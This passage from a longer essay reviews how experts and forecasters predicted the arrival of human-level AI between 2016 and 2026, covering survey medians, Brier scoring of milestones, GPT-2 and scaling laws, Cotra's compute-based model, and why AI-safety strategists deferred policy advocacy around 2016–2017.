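The 2061 date, 45 years after 2016, comes from averaging everyone's curves, with both forms of the question combined. AI Impacts explains 2057 as the median among people who named a year for a 50% chance, which was how earlier surveys had put the question. Its table rounds this to 40 years, which is presumably why some writers say 2056. Grace and colleagues used 2057 in their paper when they compared their result with Walsh's. A later team calculated 2058 to compare the 2016 survey with their own. They took the median across respondents of each of the two numbers that set a curve's shape and scale, then drew one curve from those medians, which is less sensitive to a few extreme answers.

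Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement calls. These choices shift the median by only about four years, compared with the 77-year gap between answers to the questions about tasks and jobs, but they matter more for the early tail.

### The survey after GPT-2

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran the survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) in the autumn of 2019, some months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. They contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences that Grace and colleagues had used. They received 524 responses, a few of them in March 2020 after a technical error, and could use 296 of them for the forecasts. The median forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 2060, compared with the 2058 figure the same team had produced for the 2016 survey.

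The definition had become easier to meet, since machines now had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, instead of every task. The forecast date stayed the same despite the easier definition, which suggests that respondents had, if anything, become slightly more sceptical. The team also asked people who had answered in 2016 the original question again. Among the 49 they could match, the median moved from 2062 to 2076, although so small a group could have shifted that much by chance.

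The same respondents became more optimistic about particular achievements, bringing forward 13 of the 18 milestones repeated from 2016. The date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, came forward by 29 years. These dates moved earlier even though the 2019 question was stricter. In 2016 a milestone counted once a top laboratory could have reached it within a year of trying, whereas in 2019 somebody had to have achieved it and made it public. Each milestone had only about 37 forecasts, and the overall shift was statistically significant on some tests but not others.

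Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bestseller forecast reflected recent advances in language processing. If so, researchers had noticed the progress but did not connect it with human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The team found no significant correlation between individuals' forecasts for the milestones and their forecasts for HLMI. Someone who looked only at the median HLMI forecast would have concluded that nothing had changed since 2016, while the milestones suggested that the field was moving faster than its members had expected.

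Most strategists could not see either at the time, because the paper did not come out until June 2022. But the community was well placed to hear the results sooner, since several members of the team worked at GovAI and an Open Philanthropy grant helped pay for the work.

### Scoring the forecasts of 2016

Because the milestones of 2016 included many near-term tasks, people have been able to check some of them. Levermore (2023) did so in February 2023 using the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for probabilities. It is the average of

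(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Levermore judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, while the experts had expected about nine. The experts' Brier score was 0.21. Levermore recalculated the score as if they had given different dates, to see whether they had been too cautious or too bold.

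| Version of the 2016 forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every milestone takes 1.5 times as long | 0.27 (0.26 in Levermore's summary) |
| Every milestone takes 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Actual forecasts | 0.21 |
| Every milestone comes 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every milestone comes 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

Moving the forecast dates earlier or later made the forecasts less accurate, so the experts had judged the overall pace well. It is less clear how well they predicted which tasks AI would manage first. Giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that came true, would also have scored 0.21, although nobody could have known that share in advance. But the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly shuffled the dates among the milestones, which suggests the experts had some skill at this. Levermore tried only one shuffle, and rounding probabilities down may have made the experts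 look worse than they were. AI had advanced faster than they forecast in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

Whether a milestone has been met is also partly a matter of opinion. Zhang and colleagues counted the Atari milestone as met in 2020, when DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the human benchmark on a set of old video games, but Levermore counted it as unmet. Alexander counted writing a good high-school history essay as met in 2023, the year the experts had predicted, but Levermore counted that as unmet too.

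Alexander came to a similar view of the 2016 survey. Of the milestones he could judge, the experts had put six too early and six too late. The only result outside their 90% confidence range was that AI had still not beaten the best human players at Angry Birds.

Alexander then looked at the survey that AI Impacts repeated in the summer of 2022 and got a different result. Nine milestones arrived sooner than respondents predicted, and none arrived later. Some had arrived before the survey began. The program Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but respondents expected this to happen in 2027. Alexander's judges thought that ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five more milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

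Alexander graded the 2022 survey within about a year, when a milestone could have arrived too soon but most could not yet be late, so the results were bound to look lopsided. Even so, the experts had given eight of the nine milestones reached by then less than a 10% chance of coming so early. If the experts were well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones should have come that early.

The contrast between the two surveys suggests that the 2016 survey's accuracy was partly luck. Alexander thinks researchers may pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as three for something easy and fifty for something very hard, and give roughly the same number whenever anyone asks. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical milestone date slipped by three years, halfway between no change and the six-year slip that this habit alone would produce. If tasks of medium difficulty were in fact five to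 ten years away in 2016, the habit would have produced good forecasts then and bad ones in 2022.

These scores did not exist when strategists were choosing priorities, so in 2017 they could not know that the near-term forecasts would hold up. They also had no track record for long-term forecasts. Even if they had had the scores, accuracy over six years is weak evidence about a date 45 years away.

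### Shorter timelines since 2022

In the summer of 2022, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was still 2060, only a year earlier than the 2016 forecast. The year by which experts gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving had moved later, from 2025 to 2029.

A longer, well-funded forecast in 2022 does not seem to have done better than the 12-minute survey. It was run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate. Over four months, 169 people debated in teams, wrote out their reasons and competed for rewards for accuracy. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system as 2060, with a range from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' as 2046. The system had to pass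 a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game, which is less than HLMI requires. The superforecasters also gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would declare AGI to exist by 2030, and the experts gave 3%. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

Paying for a better forecast in 2016 would not obviously have led a funder to expect AI sooner. In 2022, two years after GPT-3, a serious attempt still produced dates near the middle of the century, and it assigned less probability to early dates than the cheap 2016 survey had.

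Researchers' forecasts moved sharply earlier after ChatGPT. In the autumn of 2023 AI Impacts repeated its survey with 2,778 researchers from six publication venues, and the 50% date for HLMI fell from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. The 10% date came forward to 2027. The 50% date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116, so the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for jobs shrank from 104 years to 69. Answers still depended on how the question was asked. People who named a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, though even 34 years was sooner than the previous year's combined forecast.

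Metaculus, a website that weights its users' predictions by their past accuracy, was more volatile. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the site's median forecast for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. Alexander says the forecast on an easier version of the question moved about 20 years earlier after GPT-3, then most of the way back for no clear reason, then earlier again in April 2022. Users attributed the April change mainly to a Google model that worked on the same principles as GPT-3 but used more computing power. A strategist who followed Metaculus would have been warned earlier than one who relied on the surveys, but also falsely reassured when the forecast moved back.

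The most recent expert panel is still fairly cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026. The milestone was an AI system on sale that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do agree by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and the experts gave a 25% chance of reaching the milestone by 2039. Including the 20% chance that they don't, the experts' forecasts imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts their overall median between those years.

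Some heads of AI laboratories have given much earlier dates than the panel. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists the forecasts for AGI that prominent figures made in 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected it in 2026 or 2027, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, expected it in 2029. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, was the most sceptical, at 2040 or later. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap, since a system could be considered AGI years before it was cheap enough, and good enough in every profession, to meet the panel's definition. Laboratory leaders also see models that outsiders don't, which is a reason to trust their forecasts more, but they have companies to promote, which is a reason to trust them less.

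Outsiders who expect AI soon have a mixed record as well. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in 2025, predicted that the best model would score 85% on a test of repairing real software by the middle of that year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reported that the best actual score was 74.5%. Two of the scenario's forecasters moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026). The forecasters surveyed for Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* leaned towards short timelines and did better. Their median predictions were mostly right on five tests related to AI research.

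### Which forecasts have come due

AI has advanced in mathematics decades faster than researchers forecast. In 2016 they gave AI an even chance of routinely proving theorems fit for top journals within about 43 years. In 2023 they still estimated 22 years, and 27 years for solving famous open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a $1 million reward. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that when the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in 2025 about AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040, a quarter gave an 81% chance and another quarter gave only 30%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that AI was proving dozens of theorems by the summer of 2026.

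The wording of the 2016 milestone leaves a little room for argument, since it required AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them. Even forecasters in 2026 had trouble keeping up with AI progress. Planned Obsolescence predicted that January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer it considered the prediction wrong, though on review the case was more ambiguous than it first seemed.

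Some forecasts were instead too early. Experts surveyed in 2016 expected AI to beat the best Angry Birds players by about 2020 and to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022. It had done neither when Alexander wrote in 2023. The bestseller forecasts can't be judged yet, since they were for 2034 and 2059.

The dates by which the earliest surveys gave a 10% chance of HLMI have passed. No machine could do most human professions in 2022, and none could do every task better and more cheaply than people in 2025. This is very weak evidence that the 10% estimates were unreasonable. A forecaster who gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 also gave a 90% chance that it would not arrive by then, while one who gave it a 1% chance put the chance of non-arrival at 99%. The outcome therefore favours the second forecaster by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

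The median dates, which range from 2040 to the 2060s, are still in the future. Most forecasters have brought their dates forward because of progress since 2022, and the maths results suggest that researchers badly underestimated how soon AI would be able to do at least some kinds of intellectual work. But HLMI as Grace and colleagues defined it also covers plumbing, nursing and everything else people do. Anyone who says in 2026 that the experts of 2016 were wrong about when HLMI would arrive is comparing an old forecast with newer ones.

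## What did the pace of AI progress show by 2019, and what changed by 2022?

Besides reading surveys, strategists could watch what AI systems were able to do, which changed quickly between 2012 and 2019. Deep learning had a run of striking successes in those years, but self-driving cars, which many people expected to be one of its first great products, were repeatedly delayed. Nobody could tell from this record when transformative AI would come, but some of the successes were a reason to take an early date seriously.

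### Image recognition and Go

The successes began with ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs label photographs. A program gets a photograph wrong if the correct label isn't among its five best guesses. Karnofsky (2016) reports in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. The breakthrough came in 2012, when a deep neural network cut the error rate by 9.4 percentage points, about three times the usual yearly gain.

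Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how general deep learning was. Many people he spoke to assumed that AI would advance through a very large number of specialised insights, which would put human-level AI a long way off. Deep learning soon worked on other problems too. On a standard set of recorded phone calls, transcription errors fell from about 24% to 16% in 2011, and to 8% by 2015. Another system learned to play many Atari games without separate tuning for each. Karnofsky thought these results suggested that a few broad methods might achieve a great deal, but he considered the question open. He also warned that unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, might prove very hard and slow the whole field.

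The board game Go was the next surprise. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told *Wired* that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top player without a head start, though he disliked making predictions. Twenty-two months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one.

DeepMind put far more money and hardware into Go than the modestly funded programs from which Coulom was extrapolating, so AlphaGo's win did not show that AI was moving five times faster than experts expected. Karnofsky thought it debatable whether the result was surprising once people took the extra resources into account. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself millions of times. AlphaGo was good evidence that deep learning could match human intuition in such a setting, and that a well-funded laboratory could prove a specialist's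 forecast wrong. It was much weaker evidence about AI in science, business or politics, where a program can't practise that way.

### Computing power and self-driving cars

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published "AI and Compute", which found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold in total. Their data started with the 2012 ImageNet winner, which a graduate student had trained on two graphics cards made for video games. It ended with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo that learned entirely by playing itself.

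The trend could not last long. Doubling every three and a half months means growing about elevenfold a year. If the same money buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, spending has to grow almost eightfold a year to keep up. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 million to almost $4 billion in four years. A strategist in 2018 could reasonably have expected either a slowdown or an enormous new industry.

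Growth in the computing power used to train the largest models slowed first. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) compares AlphaGo Zero with GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a whole day. GPT-3 came two and a half years later and used 3,640, only about twice as much. Anyone extending the old trend would have expected the largest run of 2020 to be more than 400 times the size of AlphaGo Zero's.

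Self-driving cars were the best-known evidence for slow progress. In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel by 2021. The same year, Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but no such trip took place. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a small paid taxi service near Phoenix in December 2018, but mostly kept an employee behind the wheel. In April 2019 Ford's chief executive admitted that the company had overestimated how soon self-driving cars would arrive.

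These delays were fair evidence that a good demonstration can be far from a dependable product. A self-driving car has to handle rare situations its makers never thought of, and it can kill someone if it fails. This applies less to AI that writes text or code, because a person can throw away a bad draft. Karnofsky's advisers had also left self-driving cars off their 2016 list of notable advances, because academic researchers did not find the progress especially impressive. Someone who followed their reasoning had little reason to revise a forecast for transformative AI when self-driving cars disappointed.

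### What GPT-2 could and could not do

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It is a language model, a program that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Multiplying these estimates together gives the probability of a whole text:

*p*(text) = *p*(word 1) × *p*(word 2 | word 1) × *p*(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

In practice, the program often predicts pieces of words rather than whole words. During training, it adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it gives real text a higher probability. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its 2018 predecessor. Its training data was 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. To avoid junk, OpenAI chose pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had voted up.

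In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) suspected that learning to predict text would teach a model many other skills. Web pages contain summaries, translations and answers to questions, so a program that predicts web pages well has to pick up some of the skill that went into writing them. The team tested this on GPT-2 without any further training. To get a summary, for instance, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article, as people do online before a short version, and let GPT-2 continue.

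| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 70.7% | Previous record 63.7%, people above 92% |
| Guessing the last word of a long passage | 63.2% | Previous record 59.2%, people above 95% |
| Answering questions about a text (score out of 100) | 55 | People 89 |
| Translating French into English (standard score) | 11.5 | Best system trained without paired translations 33.5 |
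| Summarising news articles (standard score) | 21.4 | Three random sentences from the article 21.0, best system 32.8 |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 4.1% | Systems that could look up documents 30% to 50% |

The translation score was poor, but it surprised the researchers because they had tried to remove pages in other languages, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. GPT-2's summaries often confused details, such as how many cars had crashed, and were barely better than random sentences from the article. Radford and colleagues judged GPT-2 "still far from use-able" as a practical tool for such tasks.

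GPT-2 was much better at writing. It could continue an opening in the same style for a page or more, and its story about scientists finding unicorns in the Andes became famous. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says that about half of the samples were reasonable when the topic was common online, and fewer when it was technical. GPT-2 also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

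OpenAI worried that people would use the full GPT-2 model for fake news, spam and impersonation, so at first it released only a version with 117 million parameters. In May 2019 it published a version with 345 million and shared the larger ones with selected partners. It called this policy staged release. It published the full model that November.

### Breakthrough or hype?

Many language researchers thought the announcement was overblown. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, Matt Gardner complained that journalists had received early access but no researcher he knew of had. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, called the results "interesting but not surprising" in a blog post a few days after the release. He thought any of dozens of laboratories could have produced them within a month or two, which made withholding the model pointless.

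Lipton considered GPT-2 good work but objected to the publicity and secrecy around it. He said the whole field was already on the same path. For a strategist, that was arguably more worrying than a lone breakthrough, because it meant no single company could hold the technology back.

Other specialists were more impressed. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching a dialogue program's output in late 2016 for a single sentence that made sense in context. Two years later, GPT-2's unicorn story shocked the same writer. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) agreed with the critics that the model contained no real algorithmic advance, but thought they were missing the point, because showing that something is possible is often the hardest step in technology. Howard estimated that others could now copy the model for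 about $100,000.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who later reviewed the expert surveys, wrote two essays on GPT-2 that month. In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), he compared its stories to dreams, in which the setting is right but characters appear and vanish for no reason. He suggested that the brain is also a prediction machine, and that GPT-2 may just be a much weaker one. The second essay, which the SSC Podcast (2019) also broadcast, opens with a machine-learning researcher's objection that GPT-2 was only "a brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blended up the internet. Alexander replied that people blend their experience too, just more finely.

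The second essay, *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence* (2019), goes further and argues that a stronger predictor could pick up reasoning in the same way that GPT-2 had picked up smaller skills. Nobody had taught GPT-2 to count to five or match a phrase to its acronym, but it had learned to do both. Alexander imagined a model with almost unlimited data and computing power that had to predict the next line of a mathematical proof. The simplest way to do this well might be to learn how mathematics works. The argument makes it plausible that prediction could lead to general intelligence, but it doesn't show how much data or computing power that would take, so someone could accept it in 2019 and still expect transformative AI in 2080.

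The psychologist Gary Marcus drew the opposite conclusion in early 2020, in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient. Marcus asked GPT-2 to continue simple stories. In one, two trophies were on a table and another was added, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. In another, one cookie was put on each of four plates, and it gave the total as 24. It got about a fifth of the questions right on a small test he devised. Marcus praised its fluency but thought it didn't understand what it was saying, and saw its failures as a sign that researchers should invest in other approaches. He was answering Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, who had told *The New Yorker* in October 2019 that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would, in effect, understand.

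*Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), by Sarah Constantin, helps explain how informed people could disagree so much about GPT-2's output. The text looks fine to someone skimming, but a careful reader notices that in one sample the unicorns have one horn in one sentence and four in the next.

Some members of the AI safety community saw the significance of GPT-2 early. *Implications of GPT-2*, a post on one of the community's forums, said it would not be surprising if a future version proved decisive, for example by imitating safety researchers well enough to do their work. But the post gave no date or probability.

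### Why GPT-4 did not follow from GPT-2

In 2019 there was much less evidence than there is now that GPT-2 was a step towards anything like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Radford and colleagues had trained four models of different sizes, and most scores improved with size. They described the improvement as log-linear, meaning that each doubling in size adds about the same amount to the score. But on the test of guessing a passage's last word, the gains were shrinking.

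| Parameters | Accuracy | Gain per doubling in size since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 6.1 points |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 4.1 points |
| 1.5 billion | 63.2% | 3.1 points |

On a test of filling in missing nouns in children's books, the largest of the four GPT-2 models did very slightly worse than the second largest. Readers could expect further gains because all four models were still improving when training stopped, or they could extend the trend in the last column and expect the gains to run out. Either forecast would have been extrapolated from a thirteenfold range of model sizes, and GPT-3 was more than a hundred times bigger than GPT-2.

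Even a perfect forecast of the scores would not have revealed what a larger model could do, because an important new ability can change the overall score very little. Gwern gives the example of a program that learns to match names with pronouns, so that it writes "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things" instead of guessing between "he" and "she". Readers would notice the difference immediately, but the program's average accuracy would improve only slightly because so few letters depend on it.

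Someone also had to believe that larger models would work and pay for them. OpenAI later added methods that readers in 2019 could not have evaluated, including training on people's ratings of a model's answers. A reader in 2019 could have inferred that bigger models would probably be better, as OpenAI itself had suggested, and that unsupervised learning was less of an obstacle than Karnofsky had feared in 2016. Both were reasons to give more weight to early dates for advanced AI, but neither was a reason to expect GPT-4 within four years.

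### Scaling laws and GPT-3

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", which greatly strengthened the case for larger models. They measured how badly a model predicts text using a standard score called loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. Loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the size of the model, the amount of data or the computing power, in some cases over a more than ten-million-fold range.

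Gwern quotes the version of the curve that OpenAI fitted to GPT-3 and its smaller relatives:

loss ≈ 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048),

where *C* is the computing power used for training, in petaflop/s-days. Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or about 0.9, and so cuts it by about a tenth. GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days give a loss of 1.73, and a thousand times more would give 1.24. From 2020 on, a strategist could estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before anyone had built it.

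GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and a design very similar to GPT-2's. It could pick up tasks such as simple arithmetic, translation and unscrambling words from a few examples, and it also wrote short programs that mostly worked. Gwern estimates that training it cost about $5 million, a large sum for a research project at the time but trivial for a government or a big company. OpenAI let outside users try it within months of the announcement.

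Even enthusiasts had not been sure this would work. Gwern had read the scaling papers but thought other large models suggested the curve was starting to flatten. He knew of nobody who had made a quantitative prediction that these abilities would appear at this size, and he could not say which abilities the next model would gain.

The rest of the field responded slowly. In late October 2020, five months after the announcement, Gwern could find no comparable model from another laboratory with more than 17 billion parameters. He thought an arms race over larger models was unlikely because rival laboratories did not believe in the approach. So a strategist who accepted Gwern's 2020 views on the technology might still have expected the industry to move slowly.

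### Who expected fast progress before 2020?

Gwern names five people who believed early that larger neural networks would become far more capable: Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ilya Sutskever, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei. Moravec, a roboticist, left the clearest early record. In 1998 he compared the speed of computers with estimates of the speed of animal brains. He predicted that affordable machines would match lizard and mouse brains in the 2010s and human brains in the 2020s, and that AI would improve as the hardware did.

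At the end of 2011, Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote on his blog that his probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI peaked in 2025 and had an average of 2028, unchanged from earlier years. He relied heavily on the growth of computing power. Few other forecasts were public and precise enough to score later.

Part of this reasoning was easy to check, since anyone could look up computer prices and see whether Moravec's curve was holding. But Moravec and Legg also assumed that researchers would find the right methods once hardware was cheap enough, and no test available in 2011 or even 2016 could settle that. Gwern was highly sceptical of this idea when he first became interested in AI in 2004, and says he changed his mind as evidence accumulated after 2010.

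Gwern also drew up his list after GPT-3 had made these people look right. Earlier optimists had been badly wrong, including the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Karnofsky, who looked into this history, thought there was a good chance he would have believed the exaggerated forecasts of that era. He saw little sign of similar overconfidence since the 1970s, so he discounted researchers' optimism only moderately.

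The forecast most relevant to the AI safety community came from Karnofsky, who in May 2016 put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more. He had spent much of the previous year on the question with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They tried to list the main unsolved problems in AI, and found that the list was not clearly very long and that several problems might have the same solution.

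Karnofsky published this conclusion but could not publish most of the evidence for it, which came from many undocumented conversations. The list of problems was also still an unpublished draft. He acknowledged that the post would probably not convince outsiders, and that his advisers were friends rather than a representative sample of researchers. Strategists elsewhere could not check the evidence and had to decide how far to trust him. Open Philanthropy, the community's richest organisation, had direct access to someone who would soon help lead OpenAI's work on larger models, so it was the best placed in the community to know in 2016 that an early date was a serious possibility.

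### How forecasts moved between 2020 and 2022

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released a draft report on the same question. Unlike Karnofsky, she showed her working. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative model, using several comparisons with biology, such as the computing a human brain does between birth and adulthood. These estimates differed enormously, so she gave each a weight and combined them into a single distribution. She then forecast how much computing power the largest project could afford in each year, given falling prices and rising budgets. In simplified form,

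P(transformative AI by year *y*) = P(computing needed ≤ computing affordable in year *y*).

Readers could change any of Cotra's assumptions and see the effect. Her own median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, she moved it to about 2040. Her two forecasts and Karnofsky's all give a chance of transformative AI by 2036, so they can be compared.

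| Date | Forecaster | Chance of transformative AI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Karnofsky | At least 10% |
| September 2020 | Cotra | About 15% |
| August 2022 | Cotra | About 35% |

Most of the change came in the last two years, and only part of it was due to new evidence. Cotra said that language models had kept improving with size, sometimes surprisingly fast. She had also somewhat lowered her bar for transformative AI, because automating AI research itself might be enough, and had come to think that kinds of training that needed less compute could work. In principle, she could have made some of these changes in 2020 by thinking harder about evidence she already had.

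Professional forecasters also underestimated progress in these years. In August 2021 Steinhardt, who had advised Karnofsky in 2016, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict results on several AI tests. One was a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected the top score to reach about 13% by June 2022 and around 50% only in 2025. On 30 June 2022 Google announced a model that scored 50%. Metaculus's forecast for general AI swung back and forth over the same period, so it was not a reliable guide either.

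"Nobody could have known" is therefore a weaker defence for 2021 than for 2016. In 2016 the best case that advanced AI would arrive early rested on old hardware curves, a few results in perception and games, and private conversations. By 2021 a strategist could read the scaling laws, try GPT-3 and rerun Cotra's model with different assumptions. All of this was public, and a sceptical funder could have hired someone to spend a few weeks checking it. The check would not have shown that advanced AI was coming soon, since Cotra's report gave about a 15% chance within 16 years and most AI researchers still expected HLMI around 2060. But by then, anyone who dismissed the early dates had a detailed public argument to answer.

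## What did strategists believe at the time, and why did they hold back?

Given the evidence available in 2016, a strategist could reasonably think that transformative AI was probably decades away and still take an early date seriously. The best record of how strategists read that evidence, and why they stayed out of politics, is what they wrote at the time. Most of their reasoning appears in three documents from 2016 and 2017: a post by the community's main funder, a guide to careers in AI policy, and an essay by a founder of MIRI. The accounts people have given since ChatGPT came out are weaker evidence.

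### The funder's estimate

In May 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He published the estimate as background to Open Philanthropy's plan to make AI risk a major priority. He wrote that AI risk would probably have been a focus area without this estimate, but that it was important to ranking AI risk so high. For comparison, he put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years at 5% or less.

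Karnofsky had previously argued that a danger doesn't merit funding just because nobody can prove its probability is tiny. He thought his estimate was different because his investigation could have led to a lower one. For example, if his advisers had found a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems in AI, he might have put the probability well below 10%.

Karnofsky gave surveys of AI researchers limited weight. He found Müller and Bostrom's poll of highly cited authors the most useful, and its 10% date fell within his 20-year window. But he believed many respondents were answering off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts they could investigate. Those who replied might be unusually enthusiastic about AI and so expect it too soon. Others might extrapolate from past progress and overlook how fast the field was growing, at a time when Google had paid $500 million for DeepMind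 and OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion. An average also gives researchers working on a method that may turn out to be very general the same weight as everyone else. He thought these errors could make the dates either too early or too late.

Karnofsky relied more on his long discussions with his technical advisers, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt. Three other early-career researchers joined them for a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices and then helped refine the list of unsolved problems. Karnofsky also privately tested his conclusions on a larger number of AI researchers and saw few signs that his conclusions were clearly unreasonable. He knew of prominent sceptics such as Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky thought Ng might be right about some kinds of AI, but he could not find a systematic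 argument for that view.

So the community's main funder did not assume that advanced AI was far off. Yet in January 2019 it warned that regulating AI could be premature. It probably did not expect advanced AI any later by then, since Cotra's 2020 estimate was slightly higher than Karnofsky's. At least part of its caution must therefore have had another cause. Karnofsky's post doesn't identify that cause, because he deliberately left out how to reduce the risk.

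### Research before policy

The fullest explanation from the period is Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). Flynn had recruited staff for FHI for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme. He wrote in a personal capacity for people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and supplied many of the community's recruits. Brundage, Dafoe, Karnofsky and several others commented on drafts. Flynn stressed that commenting did not imply endorsement, but the post clearly came from near the centre of the community.

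Flynn argued that research had to come before policy. He thought the most important questions, such as how an AI arms race might develop, how openly laboratories should publish, and how rival states could come to trust each other, were too tangled and poorly defined to study by ordinary methods. Somebody first had to do what he called "disentanglement research", which meant turning them into questions that other researchers could answer. Those answers would show which direction to push in and lead to concrete policy recommendations. Lobbyists, campaigners and officials would have a great deal of work to do only after that.

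Progress was slow because very few people could do this research. Flynn said Bostrom was excellent at it and admitted that he himself had tried and failed. The best advice he could offer a beginner was to read widely, find a topic and "do magic". FHI was also short of managers and administrators, so it could not easily have employed many more researchers even if it had found them.

In the meantime, Flynn thought, the community should make few demands. He reported "a wide consensus in the community" that it was important not to act or propose concrete policy prematurely, apart from a few robust recommendations. He listed questions to which he did not know the answer:

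- Should intellectual property law for machine learning be tighter or looser?
- Should there be a national AI laboratory?
- Should governments spend more on AI research?
- How should they regulate lethal autonomous weapons?
- Should developers be strictly liable for accidents, meaning liable even when they have taken reasonable care?

Waiting seemed safer than guessing because of path dependence, the tendency of early choices to limit later ones. Flynn pointed out that soon after lobbying successfully for a law, it is hard to pass its exact opposite. If the community had persuaded a legislature to adopt strict liability and then found that the law made companies hide their accidents, it would have had to return to the same legislators with less credibility and ask them to undo their work.

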